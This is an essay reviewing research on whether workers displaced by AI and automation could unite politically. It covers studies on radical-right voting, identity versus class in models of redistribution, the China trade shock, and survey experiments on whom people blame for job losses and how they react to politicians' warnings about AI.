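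The 2019 version found no gain for left-wing parties and, if anything, some loss for the mainstream left. This seems odd because other studies had shown that workers at risk of automation want the government to do more to reduce inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of redistribution had become harder to believe when governments were short of money, that the main parties of left and right had moved closer together on welfare, and that the unions that once connected factory workers to the left had weakened. The radical right promised general protection and a return to a more familiar way of life, although its parties were often not very generous with benefits.

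So Margalit's findings and the European ones can both be right. A laid-off machinist can want higher unemployment benefits and vote for a party whose main promise is to restrict immigration. He and a socialist voter agree on benefits, but this does not make them allies, because they choose candidates on other grounds. The 2019 version also found that people with more exposure were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics, which fits the evidence of withdrawal.

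The result held after Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation. But because they calculated a person's exposure from age, gender, education and region, the score may also reflect other reasons why, say, men without degrees vote for the radical right. Differences in the pace of robot adoption between countries and years help separate the effect of robots from these other reasons, though probably not completely. The measure also doesn't record whether anyone lost a job, so the man in the example counts as highly exposed even if he now works as a nurse, in a job he likes.

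### Exposure to AI and the radical right

Robots mostly threatened manual workers, and Padilla's *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* examines whether the pattern extends to people whose work AI could do. Padilla used three rounds of the European Social Survey in 26 countries and scored each occupation by how much its tasks overlapped with the capabilities described in AI patents. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. Further analysis suggested two reasons: exposed workers wrongly blamed migration for changes in the labour market, and they trusted politics less.

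If this result holds up, the radical right could extend its support from factory workers to office workers. But the result doesn't show how people vote after losing a job to AI. The fieldwork for those rounds ran from 2016 to 2022 and ended before ChatGPT's release, so very few respondents could have lost work to a language model.

An association between AI exposure and voting can also arise because different kinds of people choose different occupations. If payroll clerks vote for the radical right more often than teachers do, they may have done so before anyone worried about AI, because of where they live, what they studied or how their pay has changed over twenty years. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats in the United States had slightly more exposed jobs than Republicans, but that doesn't show that AI turns people into Democrats. Isolating the effect of job loss would require following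 payroll clerks over several years and comparing those whom software replaced with similar clerks who kept their jobs. Such a study would resemble Margalit's, with AI in place of the recession.

### Fear of losing a job, and what work provides besides pay

Most workers threatened by AI still have jobs, so for now more of them fear losing a job than have lost one. Workers' exposure to automation is only a rough guide to this fear. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* found that in Norway, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots raised the probability that a worker feared being replaced by a machine by only 2.6%.

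Fear of losing a job may also change what people want from government less than losing one does. *Does Job Insecurity Shape Policy Preferences?*, on the Journal of Politics blog, describes an experiment in which researchers drew people's attention to risks in the labour market. The participants felt less secure about their own jobs, but they did not become more supportive of generous unemployment insurance, longer eligibility or looser conditions. The experiment does not rule out a slower effect, since a few minutes of worry during a survey may affect people less than months of expecting to be dismissed. But it gives a reason to doubt that warnings about AI will by themselves increase support for the welfare state.

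*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what workers think they would lose along with their jobs. Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. The Indian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

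Jacobs starts from a puzzling finding in earlier research that welfare payments do not seem to stop workers who lose out to technology from turning to populist parties. One possible explanation is that work provides things that money does not replace. In Jacobs's model, fully compensating someone for losing a job requires paying them their lost salary plus the money value of whatever else the job provided that they could not find outside it. If a technician earns $60,000 a year and would give up $8,000 of it for companionship and purpose they could not find outside the job, a payment of $60,000 a year leaves them $8,000 short.

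The survey asked people how important various aspects of work were to them, and most of those with jobs were sorted into four profiles. It also asked what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit if they kept their benefits, in steps from 60% to 120% of their salary. The last column of the table shows how much more or less than average each group expected AI to harm their country's political system. Jacobs adjusted these figures, which are in standard deviations, for differences such as age, education and country.

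| Profile | What they value most | Share of classified workers | Refused even 120% of salary | Expected political harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | +0.19 |
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 23% | −0.02 |
| Community | Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | −0.03 |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 17% | −0.16 |

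A fifth of all workers, including those who fitted none of the profiles, said they would not stop working even for 120% of their salary. The share was similar for low earners (21%) and high earners (22%). But about three-quarters would have quit for their full salary or less, so a guaranteed income would be attractive to most people. Asked what they would do if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 55% of status-driven workers said they would look for work or start a business, while 79% of transactional workers chose leisure or travel.

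The profiles were almost unrelated to people's incomes or the parties they voted for. This is mildly encouraging for a cross-party coalition, since a conservative and a progressive may miss the same things about a job. It also means that an income payment could satisfy some members of the coalition and leave others with much of their grievance. However, the table probably overstates how many people put purpose, company or status ahead of pay. Almost a third of the classified workers gave their top score to more than one motive, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever was rarest. This often put people who cared just as much about pay into one of the other three profiles.

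The political results don't fit neatly with the idea of a populist backlash. Transactional workers were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to politics, and status-driven workers were the least. In Britain, where Jacobs asked additional questions, transactional workers were also the furthest left on economic policy and more willing than intrinsic workers to tear down existing institutions.

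In all four profiles, people who thought AI was more likely to replace their own job had a less negative view of its effect on politics. Many of them seem to have expected the change to be good for their industry. A programmer who expects AI to replace their job, for example, may be looking forward to a better one. Among workers who expected replacement, 54% of the status-driven, 48% of the community-oriented and 44% of the intrinsic group thought AI would improve the availability of work in their field, compared with only 23% of transactional workers.

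Jacobs found the reverse pattern among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. They were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, and the increase was steeper in the three groups that valued something other than pay. Among those who expected severe harm, pessimism was 0.98 standard deviations above average for intrinsic workers, 0.96 for community-oriented workers and 0.84 for transactional workers. These differences are small compared with the rise that the groups share. Part of that rise may also reflect how people answer surveys, since someone who answers one question about AI pessimistically is likely to answer the next the same way.

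British workers who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged, especially in the status-driven and intrinsic groups. Intrinsic and transactional workers with this expectation also tended to support redistribution more. But in none of the four profiles was greater fear of replacement significantly associated with voting for a right-wing or populist party. This fits poorly with the robot studies, though they measured something different. Jacobs asked people what they expected to happen, while Anelli and colleagues estimated vulnerability from people's backgrounds.

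Jacobs stresses that the survey cannot show the direction of causation. People who already distrust politicians may expect the worst from AI, and people in dull or insecure jobs may learn to value work only for its pay. The profiles also exclude the 1,128 respondents who were not working, because they did not answer the questions about what they valued in a job. The profiles therefore show what employed people expect to miss, which may differ from what people miss after years of looking for work.

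## How identity divides people with the same economic interest

The third premise of the case for a lasting coalition is that losing their jobs will matter more to displaced workers than party, race, religion or region. But a machinist may want higher benefits and still choose a party for its position on immigration. If too many displaced workers vote this way, a policy that most people want can lose an election.

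Economists have described two ways identity can divide people with the same economic interest. People may still want help but vote on something else, or a change in how they see themselves may lead them to want less help. A campaign for a single policy could still succeed in the first case, but in the second its support would shrink.

### Parties offer policies in bundles

Most people have less than the average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. In *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*, Roemer (1998) explained why the majority still doesn't vote to tax the rich until everyone has the same. A voter in a general election can't combine one party's tax policy with another's abortion policy, so once parties also compete over religion, race or nationalism, a majority that wants redistribution may not get it. This explanation doesn't depend on the usual ones, which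 are that voters fear damaging the economy, hope to become rich or think that the rich deserve their money.

In an invented example, Party L offers displaced workers a transfer and has a liberal cultural policy, while Party R offers no transfer and has a conservative cultural policy. Of 100 voters, 60 are displaced and each gains 4 from the transfer. The other 40 have secure jobs and each loses 4. The last two columns show how much better or worse L's policies are than R's for each group, depending on how much people care about cultural policy.

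| Voters | Number | Effect of transfer | L compared with R, culture worth 3 | L compared with R, culture worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced liberals | 30 | +4 | +7 | +9 |
| Displaced conservatives | 30 | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| Secure liberals | 15 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| Secure conservatives | 25 | −4 | −7 | −9 |
| **Votes for L** | | | **60** | **45** |

When culture is worth 3, all the displaced workers vote for L, which wins 60 to 40. When culture is worth 5, the displaced conservatives switch to R and the secure liberals switch to L, so L loses 45 to 55. Nobody has changed their mind about the transfer, so it would still win 60 to 40 in a referendum. This is one reason people can win a ballot measure together without becoming a voting bloc.

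A severe shock could unite workers who would stay divided after a mild one, because someone who has lost a whole salary has more to gain from a transfer than someone whose pay has stagnated. If the transfer were worth 6 to each displaced worker and cost each secure worker 6, L would win 60 to 40 again, even with culture worth 5.

L may also gain votes by offering the displaced less. Suppose the secure workers have to pay the full cost of giving 60 people 4 each, or 6 per secure worker. The secure liberals value culture at only 5, so they now prefer R, and L is left with 30 votes. If L halves the transfer, each secure worker pays only 3 and the secure liberals return. The displaced liberals stay with L because they still gain 2 each and like its cultural policy. L's total rises to 45, though it still loses.

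Roemer's *Political Competition* (2001) develops the argument formally. A voter with income *w* judges a tax rate *t* and a cultural policy *z* by

(1 − α) × [(1 − t)w + tμ] − (α/2) × (z − a)²

where μ is the average income and *a* is the voter's preferred cultural policy. The square brackets contain the voter's income after everyone has paid the tax and received an equal share of the revenue. The last term is the voter's dissatisfaction with the cultural policy, and α is the salience of culture, from 0 to 1.

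If α is 0, the left-wing party proposes a tax rate of 100% and the right-wing party proposes 0%. As α approaches 1, neither party can win unless its cultural policy is close to what the median voter wants. The parties therefore adopt almost the same cultural policy and compete on taxes for the voters near the cultural median, who decide the election. If these voters have above-average incomes, even the left-wing party proposes no redistribution, while if their incomes are below average, even the right-wing party proposes full redistribution. The proof assumes that the parties know fairly well where the cultural median is. Real parties don't propose tax rates of 0% or 100%, so the model is useful for predicting the direction in which they move.

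Roemer compared the average income of people with the median view on a non-economic issue with the average for everyone surveyed. In a 1994 American election survey, voters who gave the median answer when asked how warmly they felt towards black people had an average income of $46,087, compared with $37,727 for the whole sample. In Britain in 1993, people with the median view on authority and personal freedom earned slightly less than average, £14,691 compared with £15,194, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Roemer's model therefore predicts that Democrats will propose less redistribution as race becomes more important to voters. It gives a weaker reason to expect British Conservatives to move left on economics as arguments about authority become more important.

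### How much bundling matters

Roemer and Lee (2004), in *Racism and redistribution in the United States*, tried to measure how racism affected redistribution. The "policy bundle effect" came from people who wanted redistribution but voted Republican because of the party's position on race. The "anti-solidarity effect" came from people who wanted less redistribution because they thought it went to undeserving minorities. By their estimate, the two effects together lowered the American income tax rate by 11 to 18 percentage points between 1976 and 1992, and each accounted for about half.

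Lee, Roemer and Van der Straeten (2005) simulated elections under different conditions in *Racism, xenophobia, and redistribution*. For 1976 to 1980, the average proposed tax rate in the model was 29% when parties competed on both taxes and race. It rose to 37% when they competed on taxes alone, which removed the bundle effect, and to 47% when racial attitudes also stopped influencing how much redistribution people wanted. The figures for Britain in 1997 were 33%, 40% and 51%.

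Nobody has observed an American election in which race played no part, so these numbers depend heavily on the model. Roemer and Lee's estimate of how much racism reduced the Democratic share of the vote ranges from 5 to 38 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. But the simulations do suggest that bundling affects real elections.

In France and Denmark, Lee and colleagues found almost no bundle effect. Hostility to immigrants still reduced the size of the public sector, by about a quarter of a standard deviation of voters' views on its size, because it made people want a smaller one. In France, the National Front opposed immigration but was centrist on public spending, so people could vote against immigration without voting for a small state. The Danish result is harder to explain, and Lee and colleagues trusted both results less because they had to use a simpler model.

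The United States has no large party that offers displaced conservatives both generous benefits and conservative cultural policies. Such a party might help more displaced people get benefits, but it could also keep them divided, with conservatives in one party and liberals in another. The two groups could still pass a law together if their parties cooperated.

A second issue doesn't always reduce redistribution. Lee and colleagues describe an environmentalist with fairly conservative economic views who might vote for a left-wing party because she prefers its environmental policy. Concern about AI could have a similar effect. A conservative parent who wants strict limits on chatbots for children might vote for a party that also promises to support displaced workers, even if that promise alone would not have persuaded them.

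### When identity changes what people want

In Roemer's model, displaced conservatives who vote against the transfer still want it. *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict* (Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini, 2021) explains how they might come to want it less. In its model, each voter belongs to an upper or lower income class and to a progressive or conservative cultural group. Voters identify with one or the other at any one time, depending on whether the conflict is greater between classes or between cultural groups. For instance, a worker may think of herself as working class during a strike and as a Christian during an argument about abortion.

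The model measures the conflict between two groups as

C = E² + (b² + k)D² − 2bED

*E* is the difference between the groups' average incomes, and *D* is the difference between their average cultural views. *k* is the importance of cultural policy relative to taxes, and *b* is how much progressive values add to a person's desire for public spending. The last term reduces the conflict when the richer group is also more progressive, because its income makes it want less spending while its values make it want more. If the conflict is greater between the cultural groups than between the classes, everyone identifies with their cultural group.

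Identity then distorts people's beliefs:

belief = original belief + θ × (own group's average − other group's average)

If θ is 0, identity has no effect. If it is positive, people's views shift towards a stereotype of their group, which exaggerates its differences from the other group. Someone who identifies as working class becomes too pessimistic about their future income, and someone who identifies as conservative becomes more conservative. The shift is the same size for moderates and extremists because it depends only on the gap between the groups.

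These beliefs determine the tax rate that a person wants:

tax rate = [v + b × cultural view − (1 + income)] / φ

Here *v* is the average value that people place on public spending, and φ is the economic cost of taxation. Income is measured relative to an average of 1, so an average income has a value of 0. People who expect to be poorer want higher taxes because they will pay less of the cost.

An economic shock can change which identity is dominant. Less educated workers tend to be more culturally conservative, so a shock that mainly hurts them widens the gap between the average incomes of conservatives and progressives. The two groups then disagree about money as well as values. In the invented example below, *k* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, so conflict is the squared income gap plus half the squared cultural gap.

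| | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Income gap between classes | 3 | 3 |
| Cultural gap between classes | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| **Conflict between classes** | **9.3** | **10.1** |
| Income gap between cultural groups | 1 | 2 |
| Cultural gap between cultural groups | 4 | 4 |
| **Conflict between cultural groups** | **9.0** | **12.0** |

The shock increases both kinds of conflict, but it increases cultural conflict more, and people stop identifying with their class. For example, if θ is 0.1 and φ is 1, a lower-class conservative underestimates her future income by 0.3 before the shock because she identifies with the lower class. She therefore wants a tax rate 30 percentage points higher than she otherwise would. Her own income does not change, but after the shock she compares conservatives with progressives, whose incomes are closer together than those of the two classes. The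 extra falls to 20 points, so she wants a tax rate 10 points lower than before. Her cultural views also become more conservative, which would lower the tax rate she wants further if *b* were above 0.

People who lose income may react differently, because in the same equations a fall in a person's own income raises the tax rate they want. In this example, anyone who lost more than a tenth of the average income would want more redistribution than before, even after switching to a cultural identity. A laid-off worker could thus want more help while her neighbours wanted less, the pattern Margalit found in the Great Recession. Bonomi and colleagues predict that even the losers from some shocks will want less redistribution. This requires either that identity affect beliefs more strongly than in my example or that the personal losses be small.

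The two models imply different strategies for an organiser. If Roemer is right, displaced conservatives will support the transfer whenever they can vote on it separately, so a referendum or a single-issue campaign can succeed however bitter the cultural conflict becomes. If Bonomi and colleagues are right, the cultural conflict also reduces support for the transfer itself, so the organiser has to keep people thinking of themselves as workers. Roemer and Lee's estimates for the United States suggest that both models can be true of the same electorate.

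American surveys fit the identity model fairly well. Bonomi and colleagues found that disagreement over immigration, race and abortion rose sharply after 2008, while disagreement over redistribution stayed level or fell, even though inequality was growing. They also used a statistical method to sort people by opinion into two groups. Between 2000 and 2008, the groups differed almost entirely over redistribution, and income class predicted who belonged to which. Between 2012 and 2016, they differed over culture too, and religiosity had become the main predictor. But the surveys did not record people's identities or the beliefs that identity is supposed to distort, so Bonomi and colleagues say they cannot test the mechanism rigorously. Party leaders might have produced some of these changes by persuading their supporters.

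### Chinese imports and local politics

The surge in Chinese imports after 2000 is a better test because it hit some places much harder than others. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. American manufacturing disproportionately employed white men without degrees, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, so the job losses fell heavily on a group that already leaned conservative on cultural questions.

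*Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared political changes in local labour markets that were more and less exposed to growing Chinese imports. It measured each market's exposure by combining its mix of industries with the growth of Chinese imports in each industry. Because imports can also rise when Americans buy more, it isolated the growth that came from China's rising capacity to export.

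Among counties more exposed to Chinese imports, those with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. Contrary to the third premise, similar economic shocks moved places in opposite political directions depending on their racial make-up. Republicans gained overall because there are far more white-majority districts.

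Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data by race increases the risk of a false positive, and they call their evidence of an ideological realignment strong but not definitive. County results can't show how the people who lost their jobs voted. Republicans did especially well in competitive districts, where a small shift could change the winner, and their gains in seats did not come from a large rise in their share of the congressional vote.

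The results also don't establish why white and minority areas diverged. When factories close, more people need benefits and the local government collects less tax. White and minority voters may then support different parties because each group expects its party to protect its share of the money. This explanation doesn't require anyone's identity to change. Autor and colleagues cannot rule it out, though they point out that the identity models also predict greater support for trade protection, which did occur.

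Autor and colleagues cite Feigenbaum and Hall's finding that import competition made members of Congress more likely to vote for protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. So Democrats and Republicans from districts hurt by imports could vote for the same trade bill even as their districts grew further apart on nearly everything else.

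### Layoffs, race and identity

*Gone For Good* (Baccini and Weymouth, 2021) examines manufacturing layoffs in general, including those caused by automation as well as imports. It argues that deindustrialisation threatens white people's status as the dominant group, and that some white voters respond by supporting candidates who they think will both repair the economy and defend the racial hierarchy. In the three presidential elections from 2008 to 2016, white voters were more likely to support Republican challengers in places with more manufacturing layoffs. A 2019 draft also found that, at the county level, voters punished the party in power more for layoffs of white workers.

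Democrats held the presidency in 2012 and 2016, so it is hard to tell whether people who voted Republican in these elections were voting against the party in power. A white worker who blamed Barack Obama for a closed factory might have voted Republican without any concern for racial status. However, layoffs of white workers and layoffs of other workers were associated with different voting patterns. This gives some support to the status explanation, because anger about the economy alone doesn't obviously explain the difference.

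Gennaioli and Tabellini (2023), in *Identity Politics*, looked more directly at what people wanted. In regions more exposed to Chinese imports, religious voters became more opposed to immigration and poor voters became less supportive of redistribution. Members of Congress from these regions, particularly Republicans, adopted more conservative rhetoric. In the 2024 version, they add that both changes came before Donald Trump's election in November 2016. Bundling alone does not easily explain why poor voters' support for redistribution fell. The fall matches the identity model's prediction, although the laid-off people in Margalit's study moved the other way. Gennaioli and Tabellini compare whole regions, where most poor people had not just lost a job.

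Gennaioli and Tabellini also surveyed 3,000 Americans in early 2022 and asked what defined their identity "first and foremost". About 69% gave answers the researchers classified as culturally conservative or progressive, such as their religion, race or local community. About 15% chose their economic class, and 17% chose a political party. Cultural identity predicted views on economic policy better than class identity did. Conservatives and progressives differed by 0.56 standard deviations, whereas people who identified with the upper and lower classes differed by only 0.20.

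The survey probably understates the importance of class, because class was one of eight options and people could choose only one. A Catholic nurse might have felt just as strongly about being working class. Cultural identity also did not determine how people voted. Among the cultural conservatives, 36% said they had voted Democratic in 2020 and 45% said they had voted Republican. An organiser who assumed that no churchgoer could be recruited would overlook many who already vote Democratic.

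### Can class become more important again?

All this evidence comes from a period when cultural conflict was growing, but in the identity model the process can also run in reverse. Bonomi and colleagues cite the American realignment of the late 1930s and 1940s, when industrial unions tried to unite black and white workers. The unions acted partly on principle, but they also knew that employers could use black workers to break strikes if the unions excluded them, which gave members a practical reason to see one another as workers first.

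Recessions can also shift attention to economics, though perhaps not for long. In Roemer's data, Americans naming important national problems listed 1.2 moral or social issues for every economic one in 1988 and 0.6 in 1992, with a recession in between. By 1994 the ratio had risen to 2.1, the highest in the twenty years he examined. If AI job losses came in a sudden wave followed by recovery, a coalition might have only a few years before its members' attention returned to the issues that divide them, though continuing losses would give it longer.

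Local organisations may help class identity survive between crises. Many Midwestern towns turned right after their factories declined, but some did not, which Ternullo (2024), in *What We Get Wrong About White Workers*, argues is explained by their long traditions of labour militancy. This suggests that job loss does not inevitably move white workers to the right. It is less encouraging for laid-off office workers, most of whom live in places without such a tradition. Towns with strong unions may also have differed in other ways that kept them on the left.

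The parties' economic policies matter too. In a model by Krasa and Polborn (2011), whether voters divide along economic or social lines depends partly on how far candidates differ on taxes. If both parties promised displaced workers the same support, those workers would have no economic reason to prefer either one. In the example of 100 voters, R could match L's transfer and win 55 to 45 on culture. The displaced workers would get the money but split their votes between the parties. They would then need some other reason to stay together, such as a threat to take the money away.

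### If graduates lose their jobs

The China shock mainly hurt people who already tended to be culturally conservative. AI may hurt more graduates, who tend to be progressive, and this could reverse the mechanism. Gennaioli and Tabellini expect labour-saving technology to have effects like those of trade "if they increase the skill premium", meaning the extra pay that skilled workers earn. If AI reduced that premium, the incomes of progressives and conservatives would move closer together. In the example above, class conflict would again outweigh cultural conflict if the income gap between the cultural groups fell from 2 back to 1. Large gains for the owners of AI companies would also strengthen class conflict by widening the gap between classes.

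Roemer's model gives another reason for hope. In 1994, American voters with the median view on race had incomes 22% above the average. If AI pushed their incomes below the average, which at the time would have taken a fall of about 18% relative to the average, even a right-wing party would have reason to offer more redistribution when cultural conflict was intense. These figures are more than thirty years old, and race may not be the most important cultural issue today. But they show that the effect of AI depends less on how many progressives lose their jobs than on what happens to the incomes of people in the cultural middle.

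Job losses from AI might not narrow the income gap between cultural groups enough to matter. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats' and Republicans' jobs differ only slightly in their exposure to AI, and AI also threatens clerical workers, many of whom earn little. If job losses followed exposure closely, the gap would barely shrink. Cultural conflict could also grow for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over immigration, and outweigh the effect of more similar incomes.

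In Gennaioli and Tabellini's model, a political party gains votes by spreading stereotypes that inflame whichever division is already salient, because its supporters pay more attention to the message than its opponents do. Party leaders who feared an economic alliance would have a reason to revive a cultural conflict, as North Carolina's Democrats did with racial appeals in 1898. But if class became the salient division, the same incentive would lead parties to inflame economic conflict, and politicians might then compete to emphasize what displaced workers have in common.

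## Agreeing on who is to blame and what to do

Displaced workers who put their shared loss ahead of party and religion would still need to agree on a diagnosis (who or what caused the loss) and a remedy (what the government should do about it). People can agree on a remedy without sharing a diagnosis. For example, two bookkeepers may both want a year's freeze on layoffs, one because she distrusts the firm's new software and the other because he thinks the firm plans to hire abroad. A coalition can tolerate different diagnoses for a while, but experiments show that what people blame affects what they want done.

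### Whom people blame for a layoff

In mid-2018, Di Tella and Rodrik showed about 5,700 Americans an invented news story about a clothing factory (*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, 2020). In six versions, the factory was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and only the cause differed. A control group read about the same factory with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose one of three government responses: do nothing, give the workers financial help such as unemployment pay or training, or restrict clothing imports. The table shows the percentage who chose import restrictions, adjusted for factors such as age and education.

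| Cause given in the story | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job losses (control) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| Management failures | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Automation and other new technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% | 9% | 29% |
| Production moving to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |

A sixth version, which added a sentence about labour abuses in developing countries, gave almost the same overall result as the plain Cambodia story.

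Some Trump supporters wanted tariffs even when technology caused the job losses, though tariffs would not stop a factory from automating. Trump supporters were 17 percentage points more likely than Clinton supporters to want import restrictions when the cause was technology or bad management, and 40 points more likely when the jobs went to Cambodia. A cross-party campaign would therefore be easier if people blamed machines or managers rather than foreigners.

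Management failure was also the only cause that significantly raised support for financial help, by about seven points. Di Tella and Rodrik attribute this to people not wanting to reward managers for their mistakes, since tariffs help employers as well as workers. An organiser who wanted better benefits for workers replaced by AI might do well to describe the replacement as a choice by executives rather than as technological progress. But the experiment did not test this. The managers in the story were incompetent, and people may judge a profitable decision to automate differently. Participants also could not choose to restrict the technology itself, which is the remedy many opponents of AI now want.

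*(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) reports two experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Whether job loss was blamed on trade or automation changed people's support for trade, their negative emotions about the loss and their belief that tariffs could bring factory jobs back. White Americans who read about even one job lost to trade also expressed a stronger sense of national superiority. A coalition that included immigrants would have trouble with members who reacted this way.

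Facts alone appear to do little to change whom people blame for job losses. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that automation threatened far more jobs than immigration or trade did. Their views on immigration and trade did not change. This is compatible with Di Tella and Rodrik's results, because a story about one factory gives readers a particular event to judge, whereas they weigh a general fact about the economy against opinions they have held for years.

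People may also believe that machines take jobs and still prefer to act against foreigners. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, points out that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing work to it. Her survey experiment supports the idea that they look for substitutes, such as policies against outsiders, that they think will protect domestic workers without holding technology back. A study by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked participants to decide whom a company should lay off. They chose to dismiss a larger share of immigrants when the company was adopting automation than when it was restructuring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*

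There is some evidence for the opposite reaction. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* summarises research by Jackson, Castelo and Gray, who found more prejudice in the countries automating fastest but also thought robots could reduce it. In their explanation, the effect depends on how people experience automation. If firms gradually stop replacing staff who leave, people compete for fewer jobs without seeing an obvious cause, and prejudice grows. If people can see robots taking over human work, they may feel solidarity with other humans, whatever their background.

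So far, AI has reduced employment mostly through unfilled vacancies, which on this account make a coalition harder to form than layoffs would. A rejected graduate never sees the software that does the work, but she may well hear that the firm has hired people on foreign visas.

Politicians have had their own reasons to talk about causes of job loss other than automation. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries extracts from speeches by candidates who promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in consumer demand. Support for protecting workers was lowest when technology was the threat. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, suggest that economic nationalists hesitate to restrict automation because they do not want to weaken industries in which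 their country leads. This would apply especially to AI in the United States. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to weigh changes in jobs against changes in prices, and respondents generally preferred generative AI to offshoring.

Borwein and Bonikowski's experiment also varied the candidates' language. Some speeches included populist attacks on elites, some included both these attacks and ethno-nationalist appeals, and some included neither. All three kinds attracted workers who felt vulnerable to technology. A candidate could therefore attract these workers without attacking immigrants, but a rival who attacked immigrants could attract them too.

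### What happens when politicians talk about AI

Most people already suspect that AI will eliminate jobs, so a campaign may need to focus more on getting them to act than on changing their minds. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied both in an experiment with 11,418 people, divided almost equally among the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, 66% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Few knew much about AI. Asked whether language models work by prediction, by fixed rules or by copying the human brain, only 24% correctly chose prediction.

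Everyone outside the control group read one of three statements by an invented politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Battiston and colleagues then asked about policy and presented three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. People could say they would sign one or none, and at the end of the survey they received a link to the petition they had chosen. In the control group, 45% said they would sign: 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

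| | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

The three statements moved opinion in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to act, and two made them less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which may explain why parties have avoided the subject. But the pessimistic statement matters most for a coalition of displaced workers, and it did not significantly reduce willingness to sign. Its warning about job losses seems to have made people want government action without making them more likely to ask for it.

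Most people who said they would sign a petition did not, though signing takes little effort. Almost 43% of the sample intended to sign, and only about 3% did. Of the signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition and 36% for the pessimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on intentions to sign.

The design may also have hidden a small mobilising effect of the pessimistic statement. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, while the control group had no statement to read. The extra effort may have tired or annoyed some people. Others may have given up, which would help explain why the control group ended up about a fifth larger than each of the others.

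Some of the detailed results are better news for a coalition. The effects did not differ significantly between left and right or between the three countries. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic and balanced ones raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced one. But the statements polarised people who were not in work, education or training and those in jobs highly exposed to AI, pushing them towards the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. These are the people a coalition of the displaced would most need to unite. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this polarisation could be due to chance.

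The fieldwork ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, and there is good reason to doubt that the experiment would give the same result in late 2026. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view of AI beforehand. In an open question, 30% of the control group gave no answer that the researchers could classify as optimistic, balanced or pessimistic. As more people form an opinion, fewer can react this way. People also hear more about the subject now. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) found that the share of parliamentary speeches mentioning AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and that the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% to 34%.

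Party labels could matter even more. Battiston's politician had no party, so a conservative could agree with him without siding with the left. Real warnings about AI come from people such as Bernie Sanders, whom many conservatives distrust. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already followed party lines. Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that politicians could easily exploit these differences. Battiston's results are therefore a better guide to how people react to a new issue than to how they would react in an election after the parties have taken sides.

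The finding that the effect of a single speech wore off probably still holds. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. A movement would therefore have to keep repeating its message, which takes money and organisation.

### What parties propose

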